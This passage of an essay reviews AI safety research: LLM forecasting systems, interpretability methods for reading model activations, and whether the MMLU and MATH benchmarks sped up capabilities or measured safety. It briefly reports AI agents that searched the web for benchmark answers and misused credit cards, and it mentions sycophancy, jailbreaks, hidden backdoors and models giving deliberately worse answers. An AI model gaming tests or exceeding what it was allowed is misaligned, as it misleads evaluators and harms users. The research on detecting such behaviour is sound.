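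GPT-4 then receives the 15 most relevant summaries, with instructions to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, give a first probability, and adjust it after checking for overconfidence and considering how often similar events happen. The system also uses a second version of GPT-4, which Halawi and colleagues trained to reason without these instructions. They generated 73,632 forecasts on older questions and kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the human crowd's forecast and within 15 percentage points of it, a limit meant to discourage overconfidence. They trained the model on the 6,000 most recent of these.

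Each version makes three forecasts. The system combines the six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions and measured its accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

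| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.208 |
| System without news or the trained model | 0.206 |
| System with news but without the trained model | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined | 0.146 |

GPT-4 alone closed about 42% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and the crowd, and the full system closed about 70%. Most of the improvement came from reading the news. The system beat the crowd on a selected 22% of forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.240 against 0.247 (lower is better), but the crowd was unsure in these cases and neither did much better than guessing. The system's main weakness was hedging: it rarely gave very low probabilities even when the evidence was decisive. Halawi and colleagues suspected this was a side effect of GPT-4's safety training.

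These tests used questions whose answers were already known. The system could search only for articles from before a simulated date, but a search engine can misdate a page and return one that reveals the answer. A few months later, Long Phan, Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting system that they called superhuman. On 177 past questions it scored 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), after a statistical correction that they had not applied to the crowd. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, reports that Halawi tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result, and it describes leaked answers as a plausible explanation.

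### AI forecasters in 2026

Live tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, and in them AI has now roughly caught up with the best humans. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so zero is a tie. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 (*FutureEval Spring Results*) and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though individual professionals still took the top four places.

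In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion on a separate live benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, although teams do better. It also asked whether the leading systems were just copying prediction-market prices. These are fair complaints about ForecastBench, but Metaculus used current forecasts from professionals who could talk to each other, and hid those forecasts from the bots.

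*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots. By November, Alexander considered AI at least as good as top humans on traditional forecasting questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

Researchers credit the Berkeley work. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explicitly builds on Halawi and colleagues, and *LEAP* (2026) cites both their system and Autocast. Halawi and two of his three co-authors also helped create *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

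The 2024 design's influence on commercial systems is harder to trace. The system that led ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi AI, works much like that design. It generates sub-questions and search queries, filters articles for relevance and combines forecasts from several models. But the Forecasting Research Institute's description of it doesn't mention the Berkeley paper, and someone could have arrived at the same steps by watching human forecasters. The design also accounts for only part of the progress. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of improvement in the models.

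### A circuit in GPT-2

In the group's interpretability work, researchers propose an explanation of what happens inside a model, and others try to show that it is wrong. This work has no equivalent of the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. To do this, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads with averages and watched how the answer changed. Some of these 26 heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

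When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name over the wrong one. The explanation was still incomplete. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently, and found some. Steinhardt was the last of five authors, and the other four were at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, so this was only partly his group's work.

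Later papers used the circuit as a test case. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, who had co-written the original paper, and colleagues checked whether software could find the same heads automatically. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that scores like the 87% depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model.

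### Looking for what a model knows

A model may produce a false statement even though its internal state contains the correct answer. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover that answer without telling the method which answers were true. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a simple classifier to turn the activations into two probabilities, p₁ that "yes" is right and p₂ that "no" is right, by minimising

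[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out doing this by always answering 50%. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged wrong answers.

The formula's weakness is that any property that splits the questions cleanly in two can satisfy it, not only truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the method often learned to detect which word was there rather than whether the review was positive. Scott Emmons also pointed out that, in the original paper's own results, a standard statistical technique applied to the same yes/no pairs achieved 97% of the method's accuracy,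 so most of the accuracy came from the pairs and the new formula added little.

The method can't serve as a lie detector because nobody can be sure which property it has found. But it gave other researchers a precise proposal to criticize, which was roughly the aim of the two lists of safety problems.

### Describing activations in words

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one model to answer questions about another's activations. For example, they might instruct a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations as it handles an ordinary request. They would then train a second model, which sees the activations but not the instruction, to answer questions about how the first would behave. A user can then ask in plain English about a hidden instruction instead of designing a new classifier for each question.

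The danger is that the second model will produce a fluent but made-up answer. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that methods of this kind could pass the usual tests without access to the first model's activations. The descriptions often reflected information already in the second model.

This line of work has the clearest documented uptake of the three. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, say in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that their approach extends LatentQA. They trained the describing model on a wider range of tasks, and it could recover facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when the text that model was processing gave no sign of them. This partly answers the worry about made-up descriptions, because the describing model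 could not have guessed those facts and tendencies from the text.

### Transluce's tools

Transluce has turned some of these ideas into software. Its first release, in October 2024, included automatically written descriptions of every neuron in an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, and an interface called Monitor for exploring them. When the model wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, Monitor showed activity in neurons associated with Bible verses and with the September 11 attacks. 9.11 would come after 9.8 if the numbers were verses or dates. Switching off the Bible neurons corrected the answer, which is better evidence that they contributed to the error than their descriptions alone.

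Docent, from 2025, analyses transcripts of AI agents' work instead of activations. A long task can produce a transcript that nobody has time to read, and an evaluation may have thousands of them. A user describes a behaviour, such as cheating, and Docent uses a language model to find examples in the transcripts and group similar ones.

Researchers outside Transluce have used Docent to find agent behavior that scores alone did not reveal. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran more than 21,000 agent attempts across nine benchmarks and examined some of the records with Docent. Some agents had searched the web for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards when booking flights.

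## Whether the benchmarks sped up capabilities more than safety

Some critics think benchmarks drive AI progress because companies train their models to do well on them. In an online discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, one commenter argued that building benchmarks had been a core way of improving capabilities for at least ten years, and that people who care about safety should leave the job to others. The commenter then limited the claim to tests of things that developers have some reason to improve. Developers want models that know a lot and can do mathematics, so the claim still covers MMLU and MATH.

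Hendrycks himself has supplied much of the reasoning behind the charge. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and "spur large community research efforts". In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, described a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers and said that popular ones affect where effort and money go. Both papers were meant to steer that effort towards safety, but the same reasoning implies that a good mathematics benchmark can draw researchers into improving models' mathematical ability.

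The strongest version of the charge is that a safety group gave AI companies two respected, difficult tests of abilities they already wanted to build. The tests could have sped up development by directing effort, supplying training data, or rewarding the top scorer.

### Effort, data and prestige

A test directs effort partly because developers use it to choose between training methods. They try several, keep whichever scores best and try again. MATH clearly attracted targeted work. Google gave Minerva extra training on mathematics, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 on solutions to MATH problems.

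The case that MMLU sped up capabilities is weaker. GPT-4 held the record in June 2023 after seeing five worked examples, with no extra training for the test, and Steinhardt credited the gain mainly to scale. He also noted that several known tricks would probably have raised the score further, but nobody had formally published results for them, as researchers competing hard on MMLU would have done. OpenAI may still have used MMLU privately to choose between designs or training data, which the public score wouldn't reveal.

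Robustness offers a rough comparison, since it had benchmarks too. In the Hypermind contest, it improved less than forecasters expected, while MATH scores rose sharply. In a 2024 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks said image robustness improved by perhaps one or two percentage points a year. A benchmark evidently doesn't produce fast progress on its own. Bigger models were better at mathematics, which helped, and companies probably also had more commercial reason to work on it.

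Hendrycks said on the podcast that developers were probably training on MATH's 7,500 solved training problems, and that collecting a similar set would cost several million dollars. While testing GPT-4 before its release, the host had noticed that the model put its answers in boxes, as MATH requires. At $3 million, a replacement would cost $400 per problem. The saving would matter much more to a university laboratory than to a company training a leading model. MMLU is much less useful for training, because it has only about 1,800 questions outside its test set and no worked solutions.

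The most convincing argument that MMLU sped up capabilities more than safety is that high scores brought developers prestige. *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (The Markup, 2024) reported that the industry often used popular benchmarks as headline indicators of performance, and that MMLU was among the most cited. Baack and colleagues describe benchmarks as a source of social pressure, because ranking models also shows developers what to prioritise. They classified the abilities tested by the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 and found that mathematics was tested most often.

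Larger models do better on almost everything, so publicity for high scores on a broad test gives companies one more reason to pay for larger models. But companies had other reasons to build them, including paying customers, and it's unclear how much publicity for MMLU scores added to the incentive.

### Where the gain on MATH came from

In a 2023 review of his own forecasts, Steinhardt roughly broke down one year's gain on MATH. He compared Minerva, which held the record in June 2022, with the GPT-4 version that held it a year later.

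| Source of the gain | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | +4 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Training on filtered step-by-step solutions to MATH problems | +8 |
| Less mathematics-specific training data | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

The total is slightly too low, because the two records (50.3% and 69.6%) are 19.3 points apart.

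For the largest item, Lightman and colleagues had the model write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them once. They did this only to teach it to write one step per line. Steinhardt suspected that it also made the model more accurate, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, from 74% to 82%. His estimate of eight points equals that gain, so it seems to come from a different model and a different test.

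If the guesses are right, training on MATH solutions accounts for 8 of the 18 points, or 44%. If it also accounts for the missing 1.3 points, its share rises to 48%. Either way, most of the gain would have come from general improvements to GPT-4, which OpenAI wanted for many purposes.

However, the breakdown covers only results that counted for the forecast. Lightman and colleagues also found a better way to choose among a model's many answers to a problem than taking the most common one. Steinhardt says this added about 10 points, but it didn't count because the training used data that the forecast's rules excluded. With those points included, mathematics-specific work accounts for about 18 of 28 points, or 64%. The finding that it explains less than half of the gain therefore depends on a rule unrelated to whether MATH sped up AI.

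The breakdown also doesn't show what would have happened without MATH. OpenAI may have worked on mathematics partly because a respected test existed, or it may have wanted a mathematical model anyway and picked the handiest test. Methods developed on MATH may also have helped later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and most of that benefit wouldn't appear in the MATH score. If MATH did encourage OpenAI's work or help later models, its true effect could be larger than the table suggests. The effect would be smaller if other tests could have taken MATH's place, and OpenAI released one, GSM8K, later in 2021. So the table puts a loose limit on how much mathematics-specific training contributed to one score in one year, but it can't show how much sooner capable models arrived because of MATH.

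Hendrycks has given a reason to think the benchmarks did not speed up capabilities much. On the podcast he said that computing power and capabilities had a correlation of about 95% across a range of models with downloadable parameters, even though their developers had trained them in different ways. If computing power drives progress, a benchmark can matter mainly by persuading companies to buy more of it. But comparing very small models with very large ones will nearly always make computing power look decisive, so it is a poor way to find out whether better methods made the best models arrive a few months earlier.

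### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They consider the overall effect of such gains on safety unclear, because a more capable model can avoid some accidents but cause others.

They propose measuring how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves measures that tend to rise with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers can require that it leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

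Their example is anomaly detection. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at flagging unusual inputs, so anyone can improve detection just by building a better classifier, but this makes the system no safer than it would have become anyway. A method passes if it detects more anomalies than the trend predicts for a classifier of that accuracy. Such methods are also necessary, because the trend predicts that even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on detection.

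MMLU and MATH would both fail the rule if improving the score were the safety goal. Both measure general capabilities directly, so raising the score is nearly the same as raising capabilities. A defender could fairly answer that the rule is for methods and that its second step requires capability tests, and researchers have used MMLU that way. But Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested ImageNet and Atari games for that step, so the rule didn't require a new test.

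They also reply to researchers who want to advance capabilities in order to study later safety problems. They argue that many neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can leave them to others. By the same reasoning, safety researchers would leave capability benchmarks to others too, but one more benchmark would probably make little difference in such a crowded field.

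Some safety researchers reject the stricter version of the rule. One argued online that refusing all safety work with capability side effects would mean giving up realistic approaches, such as robustness and training on human feedback, in exchange for small delays. That objection applies to work with a direct safety benefit, which is harder to identify for MMLU and MATH.

### Safety tests that measure capabilities

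By 2024 Hendrycks was applying the idea to safety benchmarks. He, Ren and their colleagues examined how many of them mostly measured general capabilities. If a benchmark does mostly measure capabilities, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If B is the table of scaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

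capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

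| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations as people do | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
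| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities and computing power.

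ETHICS, the dataset of moral judgements from Steinhardt's own group, tracked capabilities more closely than the average capability benchmark did. It tests whether a model can identify what people consider right, which larger models learn from their training text. The sycophancy test measures how a model behaves, and more capable models did worse on it. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and behaviour may explain the results, but they warn against relying on the distinction without measuring.

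The study also shows how a change in scoring can fix the problem. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. On MMLU questions, models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. MMLU was useful for safety research here, though other question sets gave similar results.

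A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful, because researchers can hold the model fixed and compare safety methods on it. However, Ren and colleagues found that researchers tend to abandon such norms over time. Early work on image corruption used scores that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since a test with random answer keys would also have one.

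The correlations also change as models change. ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers find hard, may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its scores had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. The chat models in the study included Llama 3 and its contemporaries, so the figures describe an older generation of models. These correlations also can't show whether publishing a benchmark led anyone to build capable models sooner.

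### Did anyone heed the warning?

The main defence of capability tests is that they give people time to prepare. In the discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, another commenter replied that decision-makers need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, or to automating AI research. But the same commenter agreed that general tests are much more worrying than tests of specific misuse, which developers have less reason to compete on. MMLU and MATH are general tests. Hendrycks made a similar distinction on the podcast, where he described a planned test of virology skills and said he wanted scores on it to stay low.

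He also argued that the world may someday want to limit how fast AI improves, perhaps to threefold a year instead of a hundredfold, and that it couldn't enforce a limit without measuring capabilities. By then the tests would need questions too hard for people to answer, so MMLU and MATH wouldn't work.

Clear cases of a government or company acting on an MMLU or MATH score for safety reasons are hard to find. The best-documented responses came from forecasters, some of whom took the 2022 results as a warning. Officials may have used the scores in ways that left no public record. But Steinhardt's plan called for warnings that would lead people to act. Companies' use of the scores in advertising is much easier to document than anyone's use of them in safety decisions.

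Another complaint is that models reached top scores on the tests too quickly for the tests to be worth the risk. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks a benchmark is valuable even if models reach the top score on the day of its release, because it measures progress that had been only an impression. MMLU did this by establishing that models can answer exam questions across dozens of subjects. Burnham's argument answers the complaint about wasted effort but doesn't address whether the benchmarks sped up capabilities.

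The best reply to the charge that the benchmarks sped up capabilities is that someone else would have built similar tests. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski argues that people will always want a quick way to compare new models, and that the rewards for making a new test would be huge if every existing one were saturated. The many tests that followed MMLU and MATH support this. A substitute for MATH might have taken longer, since some people in 2021 thought its problems were pointlessly hard for models at the time, and GSM8K was much easier. But the contest problems were already online, so the delay would probably have been short.

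This reply also reduces the credit the group can claim. If another team would soon have published a test like MMLU, people would have got much the same warning from that test's scores, so the argument limits the benchmarks' benefit as well as their harm. The group can still claim credit for anything another team probably wouldn't have done, such as commissioning public forecasts of the scores.

### Problems that suit a conference

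A separate objection, unrelated to acceleration, is that the problems suited to mainstream machine-learning conferences may not include the most dangerous ones. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues chose research directions that people could start or continue within a few years. Hendrycks later co-wrote a post explaining that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

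Despite its choice of audience, the 2021 paper covers some hard problems, including hidden backdoors and models that give worse answers than they are capable of giving. But researchers who join a field because it has a tidy benchmark may care more about the benchmark than about the danger that motivated it. Their work can then drift, as the image-corruption work did.

Hendrycks has defended starting from present systems by arguing that experiments give quick feedback, while research that assumes a superintelligent machine gives almost none. *Safetywashing* goes further and calls the theoretical tradition in alignment a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research, because plausible arguments often failed to predict which benchmarks would track capabilities. Sycophancy is the kind of misbehaviour Steinhardt most wanted to measure, and the finding that it got worse as models became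 more capable supports the experimental side.

But the study left out hidden backdoors, anomaly detection and transparency because they had no well-established benchmarks. It also compared only existing models, so its correlations across the 26 chat models could not have revealed any failure that appears only in much more capable systems.
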